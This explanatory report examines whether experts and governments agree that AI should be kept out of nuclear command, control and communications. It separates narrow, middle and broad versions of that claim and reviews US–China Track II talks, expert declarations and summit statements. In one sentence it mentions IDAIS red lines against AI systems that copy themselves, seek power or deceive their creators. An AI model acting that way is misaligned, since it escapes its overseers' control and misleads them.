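# The expert consensus that AI should be kept out of nuclear command and control

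## What would it mean to keep AI out of nuclear command and control?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide how to respond, and order or withhold the use of its own nuclear weapons. As armed forces make more use of artificial intelligence, experts and governments have argued about how much of it should be used in NC3. Accounts of that argument often report a consensus that AI should be kept out.

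Accounts differ on what the consensus covers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, wrote of a "growing international consensus" that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a launch. As evidence he cited the November 2024 meeting in Lima where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, writes that the two presidents agreed that AI "should not control nuclear weapons", which could rule out much more than AI launch decisions. News coverage can be broader still. NDTV's *AI For Nuclear Launch Decision Is "True Doomsday Scenario"* reported a warning about automated launch decisions from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), but opened by saying that using AI to "manage"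 nuclear weapon systems endangers humanity.

People who say that experts want AI kept out of nuclear command and control usually combine two claims. There is wide support for the weaker claim, that a human must make the launch decision, but much less for the stronger one, that AI must stay out of the command system altogether. The stronger claim would exclude not only an AI that took over from the president by authorizing a launch, but also one that helped manage a weapon system, for example by checking a radar for faults.

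Much of the evidence for agreement comes from Track II dialogues, which are regular talks between experts and former officials who do not represent their governments (official talks are Track I). Participants can speak more freely than diplomats, but their agreements do not bind any state.

### One warning, from sensor to order

The American system has the most public documentation, though much of the detail is secret and outside experts have to infer it. The Congressional Research Service, in its *Defense Primer* (2026), cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the "always/never" rule that governs all of them, under which the system must always be able to carry out a president's order to launch and must never allow a launch without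 one.

A missile fired at the United States from another continent would arrive in less than half an hour. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of its engine within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track it through the middle of its flight. Software already identifies launches and calculates trajectories from this data, and human operators check the results. AI could improve the software's part of this work. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives the example of a program that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. AI could also be used for anomaly detection, which flags readings that depart from the normal pattern, perhaps because a sensor has broken.

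The next step is assessment. If the data cross preset thresholds, the warning system automatically raises an alert, but only after two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat, a rule called dual phenomenology. Software then calculates where and when each missile will land, while analysts compare the result with other intelligence. At this step, AI mostly offers sensor fusion, the merging of many data streams into one picture. Some of this merging has already happened. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a tool at the US–Canadian air defence command NORAD that combines data from more than 300 sensors whose readings used to sit in separate systems.

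If the threat looks real, commanders and advisers confer with the president over secure links. They may be in the Pentagon's command centre, or in an aircraft if an attack has destroyed the centres on the ground. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), command centres already have software that lays out options and their consequences for leaders with little time. This is decision support, meaning software that gathers or interprets information, or proposes options, for a human who decides. A more capable system could draft new options during the crisis, simulate how each might play out and recommend one.

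In the United States, the president alone has launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons, and does not share it with any machine.

The order travels as an emergency action message, an encrypted instruction to the forces. Once a human has decided, pre-programmed systems compose and authenticate the message in moments. Very-low-frequency transmitters can reach submerged submarines, and aircraft can relay the order if the ground stations are destroyed. AI could reroute messages around jammed or damaged links faster than any human operator, and it could defend the network by detecting intruders.

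In the last stage, crews confirm that the order is genuine and carry it out. Codes unlock the weapons, and a two-person rule prevents anyone from acting alone. Computers have long helped with targeting and guidance. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to speed up retargeting by reordering the target list as intelligence arrives and preparing changes for officers to approve. Automating the launch itself is also technically possible, and the Soviet Perimeter system did so in part.

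PC Gamer's *I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan project* quotes the magazine Wired as saying that the final turn of the key follows "a hundred little decisions, all of them made by humans". The point about many small decisions is useful, but humans no longer make all of them. Software decides when a heat signature is strong enough to count, which tracks belong together and when to raise an alert.

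### What counts as AI, and where the human stands

Statements about "AI" in nuclear systems rarely specify the kind of software, but the effects of a ban would depend heavily on which kind it covered.

The oldest kind of AI is rule-based. Developers write the rules, the program follows them, and an engineer can trace any output back to the rule that produced it. *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (SIPRI, 2024) dates its use in NC3 to the Cold War, when both the United States and the Soviet Union relied on it. Missile warning systems still use it. Its weakness is that someone has to update the rules whenever the world changes.

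Machine learning replaces the written rules with training. An algorithm runs repeatedly over a large set of examples and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that encode the statistical patterns it finds. The trained model then applies those parameters to new data, so it can handle cases that no programmer foresaw. But its output is hard to explain, because there may be no readable rule behind it.

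Large language models are machine learning models that developers train on enormous amounts of text and can then adapt cheaply to particular tasks. Unlike a radar classifier, such a model could summarize intelligence reports or write the briefing that accompanies a set of strike options.

Mishra and Reiner describe the AI now entering NC3 as narrow, meaning that each tool does one bounded job. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' expert workshops (2025) placed it mainly in early warning and signals processing. If "AI" includes rule-based software, it has been in these systems for decades, and a state that kept all AI out would have to dismantle much of its missile warning. If "AI" means only large language models, keeping it out would require far less.

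A second set of terms describes a person's role in a system's actions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, as when a targeting program waits for an officer's signature. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a network-defence program blocks suspicious traffic while an operator monitors it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without approval or supervision.

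*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that states understand "human control" differently, and that some may equate it with having a human in the loop and others with having a human on the loop. Having a human in the loop for one decision also doesn't ensure human review of the steps that led to it. A president can be in the loop for the launch decision even though nobody has checked the classification of the radar track that prompted it.

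### Three versions of the claim

People who speak of a consensus may mean at least three different positions. The narrow version is that a human, never an AI, must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The middle version adds that humans must control every action "critical to informing and executing" that decision. This wording comes from the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Biden administration promised to keep a person in the loop for every such action, whether the president is deciding to begin or end nuclear use. The broad version is that AI must not enter nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) at all.

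The middle version allows some uses of AI, though it is easy to mistake for a ban. In 2025, US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, repeated the 2022 promise in the same statement that announced its plan to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

Four test cases pull the versions apart.

| Test case | Narrow version | Middle version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|---|
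| AI orders a launch | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| AI ranks strike options for a president | Allows | Forbids, unless people control the ranking | Forbids |
| AI classifies a radar track | Allows | Forbids, unless an operator validates the result | Forbids |
| AI finds intruders in a communications network | Allows | Allows an alarm; forbids cutting a critical link without approval | Forbids |

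The first case is the only one on which everyone agrees, and it is the one most people have in mind when they say there is a consensus.

The narrow version allows software to rank strike options, even if a president with ten minutes left sees only the three it chose out of hundreds, because the president still makes the decision. Under the middle version, the ranking plainly counts as critical to informing the decision, so people would have to control it. It is much less clear what that control consists of. An officer who examines the ranking and can change it probably satisfies the rule, but one who has only forty seconds to glance at it may satisfy it in a formal sense only. As Su and colleagues point out, states have yet to define which specific actions must stay under human oversight, and until they do, part of what the middle version requires will remain unsettled.

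The radar track raises the same difficulty earlier in the chain, where each judgment seems less consequential but there are far more of them. Operators already validate the warning software's reports, which is close to what the middle version requires. It is unclear whether this practice will last as the volume of data grows.

The broad version looks weakest when applied to network defence. Software that detects intruders protects the channel that carries the human's order. It does not assess whether a nuclear attack is under way or advise the president on what to do. A state that refused such tools on principle would leave its launch network easier to break into. The table splits this case because a program that can disconnect a link could also block a genuine launch order or an order to stand down.

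The broad version also requires a boundary around NC3, and there isn't a clear one. Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so keeping AI out of them would mean keeping it out of much of the ordinary military. Countries also define NC3 differently, so two governments could sign the same agreement and exclude AI from different things. Su and colleagues note that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command and control, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure, from watching for threats to managing the forces.

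### The false alarm of September 1983

The usual argument for leaving the decision to humans is the story of Stanislav Petrov. He was the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the country's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched five land-based missiles. The Generation's *Pumping the Breaks on Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* recounts what followed, drawing on an earlier report. The satellite seemed to be working properly, and procedure required Petrov to report an incoming attack. He thought it unlikely that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Partly for that reason and partly on instinct, he told his commanders that the alarm was false before he could know that it was. The alarm was indeed false, set off by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

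Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, whereas in the other account he told them that nothing was happening. He did not report an attack in either account.

Petrov had an idea of how a real attack would probably look, which was not in the sensor data. Oko could not check whether an attack with five missiles made sense. This is the best reason for having a person there, and it also applies to a modern classifier trained only on what missiles look like.

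But Petrov's job was assessment, the second step in the chain, and he did not have launch authority. If he had passed the warning upward, Soviet leaders would still have made any decision to fire, which would have satisfied the narrow version, but they would have had a false report and little time to question it. Keating cites Petrov as the sort of person people picture when they call for a human to make the final decision, but his case supports the middle version, which calls for human control over what informs that decision. His case does not establish that a war would have followed, since someone further up might have had the same doubts.

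The episode also involved only one officer on one night. A more obedient human officer would have followed procedure and reported the attack. The machine at fault was early-1980s automation, so the episode is poor evidence against machine learning in particular. Developers now want machine learning in missile warning to do something close to telling sunlit cloud from rocket exhaust, and the broad version of the exclusion would keep that software out.

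## What have Track II dialogues and other expert groups concluded?

Before Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024, a group of American and Chinese experts had agreed on much the same thing. Their Track II dialogue was between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their agreement supports the narrow version of the claim, but at least one of them has since rejected the broad version in print.

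### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, described how the dialogue began in the Brookings Institution webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). After a session on AI governance at a forum in July 2019, people from Brookings asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two countries could hold talks on AI and national security, and the first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said the organizers feared an arms race in which each country would build up military AI because it saw its rival doing so.

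The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private funders, paid for the work. The teams met in neutral countries, and online during the pandemic. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

For the first few years the organizers published nothing, which took some pressure off the participants. Before the early rounds, each team circulated memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole thought these memos had more effect than the others the teams exchanged. He argued that if each side believes the other doesn't understand how the technology fails, both have a reason to cut corners on safety. The teams also worked through invented crises, some involving AI and nuclear use. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote many of them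 and made sure that either country could be the one whose system had the accident. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone kept stressing the need for a human in the loop.

The teams also published a glossary in August 2024. For each term, they compared the definitions their own governments' agencies had published and did not try to write a shared one. The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists the first six terms, including "autonomy and automation" and "human-machine interaction". Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that their discussion of "meaningful human control" was meant to map how each side's technical traditions and security culture shaped its understanding of the term. In October 2025, Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* reported that the two sides still had no agreed glossary.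 The Chinese side had begun to spell out what meaningful human control requires, while the American terminology did not include the concept.

The two teams agree that humans must keep control of a nuclear decision, but they have not settled what counts as control. This does not undermine the narrow version, because it is usually clear whether a person or a program gave the order to launch. It is a bigger problem for the middle version, which depends on what counts as control over the earlier steps.

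The 2024 Brookings commentary devotes one sentence to the teams' agreement on nuclear weapons. It reports that they had built a "common understanding" that humans, not AI, must keep control of "the final decision to use nuclear weapons" and bear responsibility for it. The word "final" narrows the agreement considerably, leaving out early warning, sensor fusion, the drafting of strike options and the network that carries the order. The teams also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, but that general principle does not address NC3 specifically. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, kept to the same scope in January 2025, when he described the agreement as an aim to keep humans in control of "nuclear launch decisions".

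The two teams do not appear to have signed a joint text on this point. Brookings published the sentence on its own site, with its usual notice that a publication represents only its authors' views, and each side has issued its own research reports. The closest to a joint publication is a paper led by Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Four members of the dialogue contributed to it, but each signed a separate part, so its proposals are those of individual members.

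### What the participants have argued since

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, has rejected the broad version most directly. In June 2026 he wrote that a complete ban on AI in NC3 is "unrealistic", and that both countries should consider the potential benefits of using AI there. He would rather the two governments break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identify the risks at each one, and agree on red lines. Sun is a member of the dialogue that people cite as evidence of a consensus, and Xiao and colleagues published his essay in a CISS collection.

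His position on human control is less clear. In the paper with Sisson, he wrote that nuclear command and control must keep to strict human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop designs. A launch system with a human only on the loop would violate even the narrow version, because it could fire without approval. Sun presumably means human-on-the-loop designs for other nuclear tasks, but he does not say which. He also warned that in many systems nominally with a human in or on the loop, the person's role has shrunk to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". He wants states to be able to demonstrate that human control is real. That would rule out the officer with forty seconds to review a list of targets, whatever the official procedure called the role.

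Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense for policy, proposed that the United States and China add to what the presidents affirmed by each pledging not to use AI to interfere with the other's NC3. This pledge would not limit how much AI either country puts into its own NC3.

Kahl also argued that any wider ban would be difficult to enforce, although he was writing about military AI in general. An outside observer can hardly tell a drone or satellite that runs AI software from one that does not. Inspectors who got close enough to check might learn things that made the system easier to attack, so one or both governments might refuse to let them in. The problem would presumably be worse for nuclear command systems, which are among the most secret that any state has.

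In his essay for the CISS collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University argued that a focus on launch authority misses most of the problem, because AI's role at the strategic level is not simply a matter of "controlling the button". Militaries are embedding AI at many points in systems where people and machines depend on each other. A leader with sole control of the button may still misjudge a crisis because of a biased algorithm, flawed training data or a deepfake. This is a good argument against stopping at human control of launch decisions, but Qi does not conclude that AI should be removed from these systems. He proposes, among other things, a channel through which the two countries could quickly check whether an AI-related anomaly is real, faked or spreading, without first settling who is to blame.

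Xiao Qian has not pressed for a wider nuclear rule either. In her paper with Sisson, she called the presidents' understanding a valuable precedent and recommended that both sides set aside the areas too sensitive for cooperation and work together on less sensitive ones. She listed cyberattacks and biological weapons as the AI risks that most deserve the two countries' attention in 2026.

Chinese experts outside the dialogue have raised the subject too. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from AI Safety in China, reported that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted official talks to cover "AI-related red lines in nuclear command". Such red lines could forbid a few uses of AI or nearly all of them.

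### Other groups and their wording

Several other groups have issued texts on AI and nuclear weapons, and some ask for more than the Brookings–Tsinghua teams did. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) describes a December 2024 meeting in Geneva of experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, including political leaders, military officials and AI specialists. The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) brought about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts to Chicago. A second assembly met at the Vatican a year later and adopted *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), which became known as the Rome Declaration. More than 200 people took part, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026).

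The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG) consists of former ministers, ambassadors and generals, most of them from Europe and North America. Its annual February statements include *Shrinking the Zone of Confrontation and Competition* (2024) and *Three Essential Steps for Reversing the Slide to Nuclear War* (2025). It issued *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026) with four other organizations, including the European Leadership Network and the Grandview Institution in China. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) summarizes a meeting in Beijing in October 2025, where Grandview hosted American, Chinese and other Asian experts. Some of the Chinese participants were serving officials.

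AI scientists have their own meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing in 2024.

| Group and date | Wording on AI and nuclear weapons | Version |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | AI should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction | None |
| Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, February 2024 | AI and other new technologies can "dangerously compress decision time" | None |
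| Strategic Foresight Group roundtable, December 2024 | Humans keep control of "all nuclear decisions", including the assessment of AI inputs | Middle |
| Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, February 2025 | AI and cyber threats have "compounded the risk of nuclear conflagration" | None |
| Nobel Laureate Assembly, Chicago, July 2025 | "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight over nuclear command and control" | Middle |
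| Nuclear Threat Initiative dialogue, October 2025 | AI is one of several technologies that could create "vulnerabilities" in nuclear systems | None |
| European Leadership Network and four others, February 2026 | AI in warning, threat assessment and decision-making "could exacerbate the risk of nuclear use" | None |
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, Rome, July 2026 | No automated system should make the final launch decision; a treaty should prohibit "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command | Narrow, with a treaty that comes near the broad version |

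The Rome Declaration comes closest to the broad version, that AI should be kept out of nuclear command, but it calls for a treaty only against "reckless" integration. Any government could sign such a treaty and then argue that its own integration was careful. The participants did not define "reckless", but they gave the treaty's purpose as maintaining meaningful human control, which suggests that they would accept uses of AI that leave such control intact.

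Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network seems to have read it similarly. In *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), he wrote that human control would require, at a minimum, that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment, can challenge its assumptions, and have the time and authority to disregard it. Those conditions only make sense if AI continues to produce assessments. He thought a treaty deserved serious consideration, but he wanted governments to start with quicker measures, such as hotline procedures for AI incidents.

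Participants in the Geneva roundtable were more specific about what the middle version would mean in practice. If a state uses probabilistic AI, which estimates how likely something is, to detect threats, they wanted operators to have another source to compare it with, similar to dual phenomenology, the American two-sensor rule. They also wanted operators to be able to understand how the algorithms reach their results. The experts chose safeguards rather than a ban, even though the Strategic Foresight Group described AI systems as not "predictable, reliable or verifiable".

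In Chicago, the laureates and nuclear experts asked for human control over the whole command system, not just over a single decision. They also worried about the people in control, and wanted every nuclear-armed state to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force. Because the US president makes that decision alone, a two-person rule would change American practice much more than requiring human control over a single decision would.

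The security networks treat AI as one danger among several. They recommend a fail-safe review, in which a state examines its own safeguards against unauthorized, accidental or mistaken nuclear use and need not disclose the results. The signatories may well believe that a human must make the launch decision, but they did not say so in these three statements, so the statements are not evidence of agreement even on the narrow version. A separate policy brief from the European Leadership Network (2025) found that cautious use of AI in NC3 could improve intelligence collection and situational awareness, while carrying "grave risks" because the technology is unreliable and opaque. The network holds no formal policy positions.

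Other US–China talks on nuclear weapons offer little more. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) describes a Track II meeting in July 2025 at which participants suggested "engagement on the responsible use of emerging technologies". An older series of 22 meetings, attended by both officials and outside experts, ran from 2004 to 2019 and covered AI as one of many new technologies. The core participants reviewed that series in *Taking Stock* (Roberts, Yao and colleagues, 2020) without trying to reach consensus views, and Roberts noted how much opinions varied within each national team.

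The IDAIS red lines concern what developers build, and a later IDAIS summary of them does not include nuclear command. That summary, in a statement Noema published as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, covers systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

None of these groups endorses the broad version. The plainest statement of it comes from Robin Geiss, the director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, in a 2026 lecture at Tsinghua. According to Yang's *Machine warfare is coming*, Geiss said countries broadly agree that nuclear command and control should stay strictly outside the ambit of AI. The wording is Yang's paraphrase, and Geiss was describing what governments think. It is weak evidence of a consensus among experts, because the expert groups that wrote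 texts together repeatedly chose milder positions.

### How much agreement in these groups can prove

Organizers choose who attends these meetings. Xiao said the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue drew on roughly 30 experts on the Chinese side and more than 20 on the American side. None of the groups polled the wider field, so readers cannot tell from their texts what share of specialists holds any given view.

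The selection of participants matters more for some conclusions than for others. People who travel to an assembly on preventing nuclear war probably favour restraint more than the average defence official does. If a ban on AI in NC3 had wide expert support, they would probably have demanded one, but they did not. The agreement on the narrow version is impressive because it includes people like Kahl, who had run policy at the Pentagon and had good reason to consider how limits on AI might weaken his country's forces.

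There are also fewer independent judgments than statements. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, chairs the board of the European Leadership Network and is vice chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. He co-convened all three of the security networks' statements with Wolfgang Ischinger, Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn, and Gryazin signed all three. Pugwash, a long-running movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, helped organize both Nobel assemblies and published accounts of them, *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) and *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026).

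Governments can ignore what these groups conclude. In 2021 the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a joint report on cyber threats to nuclear command, a danger similar to the one Kahl's pledge would address. Jiang (2026) writes that Track II participants called for attention to the problem, but that US–China policy did not reflect their points.

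R. David Edelman, an American member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue who has worked in government, considers this distance an advantage of such talks. In the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026), he said that Track II participants can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap because governments have "total deniability in the outcomes". Officials rarely have time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to develop ideas and can then adopt some or none of them. He thinks the talks have lasted because both countries are anxious about stumbling into a war, and he did not claim that the participants trust one another's governments.

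This is a fair defence of the talks, but deniability also limits what anyone can infer from them, because an idea that a government is free to disown is not its official position. The talks are also private, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the participants argued or what they left out of the published sentence.

Still, the participants have ties to their governments. CISS does research for several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, and the American team includes former officials. They are likely to know what their governments would accept, so their common understanding is decent evidence that the narrow version was acceptable to both. That knowledge may also be why Sun called a complete ban "unrealistic", which is mainly a judgment about what the two governments would accept.

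## What have the United States, China and other governments agreed to?

The American and Chinese governments accepted the narrow version, that a human must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. In one sentence of its official summary of the meeting, the White House said the two presidents agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". China's own summary echoed the point, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024).

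### What the Lima affirmation covers

The Lima affirmation does not mention AI, and only the sentences around it connect it to the subject. The presidents had just affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems, and they went on to stress that military AI calls for careful thought about its risks and for development "in a prudent and responsible manner". They evidently expected their armed forces to continue developing AI, and they did not exclude NC3 from that development.

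Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that day that the two countries had never made this statement together before, according to the White House transcript. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, he said he didn't think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might never reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". He said much of the sentence's value was that the two countries had managed to agree on something. He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start.

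The presidents did not define human control, so a government could claim to have it even over an automatic launch system that an officer can stop. They did not mention early warning, decision support or any other part of NC3. They set up no inspections or exchanges of information, so neither country has a way to check what the other is doing.

The affirmation is not legally binding either. A reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who was due to take office two months later, would carry it out. "No, obviously not," he said.

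Verification would matter most if one of the governments had a strong reason to cheat. Leaders presumably don't want to let a machine start a nuclear war, so each has its own reason to keep to the narrow version. The exception is a government that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system because of that fear, and a one-sentence affirmation would do little to restrain a government that had the same fear.

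### How later accounts widened it

Dawn's report opens by accurately describing an agreement that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. But its headline, "no AI control over nuclear weapons", could cover much more, including software that aims a missile or manages its maintenance. Guerra's later summary is also too broad.

Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, made the agreement sound broader than it was in a less obvious way. Citing Bloomberg, he wrote that Biden and Xi had "renewed their commitment to the human-in-the-loop principle". Sullivan had said that this was the first such joint statement, so there was no earlier one to renew. The presidents also spoke only of control, while "in the loop" describes a specific arrangement.

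Most of Liang's article is about American policy, which goes further than the Lima affirmation, so a reader could easily conclude that Xi had accepted that policy too. Three weeks before the meeting, the Biden administration issued a framework for national security agencies' use of AI. It barred them from using AI to remove a human from the loop for the critical nuclear actions covered by the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Agencies could ask for waivers from some of the framework's other rules, but not from this one.

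The United States had adopted the middle version as its own policy, but it agreed with China only on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan did not tell reporters whether American negotiators had asked for the longer wording.

Neither the Lima agreement nor the United States' own earlier promise would keep AI out of nuclear command. Citing Lima as a deal to do that overstates both governments' commitments, especially China's, because the United States had promised more on its own than Xi agreed to.

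### Did the experts bring it about?

In January 2025, Brookings said its dialogue with Tsinghua deserved some of the credit for the Lima agreement. This is plausible because the participants had reached almost the same position and published it before the presidents met. But the United States had promised to keep a human in the loop two years before Lima, so American officials did not need the dialogue to persuade them.

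Any effect the experts had was probably on China. Biden and Xi agreed to work together on AI risk when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, a year before Lima. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," Sullivan said. "We had this agreement today." China therefore became willing to make the statement at some point during that year.

Brookings published the teams' common understanding in 2024. In early May of that year, a US State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide on nuclear use. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva later that month, but Reuters reported that the talks were not thought to have touched on nuclear decisions. That autumn, China still seemed reluctant to make such a commitment. A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently declined to endorse a document from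 a conference in Seoul, which the reporter described as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan said he couldn't speak to China's reasons.

The experts could reach Chinese officials through the Tsinghua center's work for the foreign ministry. But the White House attributed the presidents' statements on AI to the governments' own AI dialogue and their support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. Sullivan did not mention outside experts when he explained the agreement. That is only weak evidence against Brookings, since governments seldom credit unofficial talks.

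The dialogue most likely made the sentence easier for Beijing to accept by showing that respected Chinese specialists saw no harm in it, but nobody has shown that the presidents would have failed to agree without the dialogue. The connection also weakens the common argument that the experts' agreement and the governments' agreement are two separate signs of consensus. The American position came before both agreements, and the dialogue's participants knew what it was.

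### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the Beijing summit in May, recorded an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had also agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). His statement did not mention nuclear weapons. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists on US–China technology relations were uncertain how much the new channels would achieve.

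When Xi visited Washington in September, he said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that the development of AI is "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi's phrase resembles the Lima affirmation, but he was talking about AI development in general, and a country could follow his advice without changing anything in its nuclear forces.

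At their September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

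The incident channel is close to what Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, had proposed. It could help if, for example, one country's warning software mistook a satellite launch for an attack. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel also doesn't limit the AI that either country installs. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, was much harsher about the summit. He thought people might remember it as a "fatal blunder" in which both governments and the AI industry put ceremony ahead of action.

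The third meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in China, and the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding on military AI between Trump and Xi alone. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

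Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional operations, but it is looser about the human's role. A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so a human would have to be involved, but an officer who only confirms a list of targets is involved without controlling the decision. In the same interview, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, a far larger category than major operations. He did not mention nuclear weapons or NC3.

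No official text settles which of these he meant. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", the same general phrase Xi used in September. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

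The Lima statement is still the better evidence of what the two countries accept, even though a different American president agreed to it. Bessent's remarks suggest that the Trump administration does not object to the narrow version. They do not support the broad one, and in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command had called AI "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

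### Britain, France and the vote at the United Nations

Britain and France have gone further in public than China. Both say their long-standing policy is to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. This is the middle version, and its wording is nearly the same as that of the American promise of 2022.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly quoted that policy and the Lima affirmation in its first resolution on AI in NC3, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), known as resolution 80/23. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". It therefore did not ban AI from NC3, but assumed that some systems will contain it.

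The resolution also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It cited no existing declaration from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. It does not define AI or human control, and it is not legally binding.

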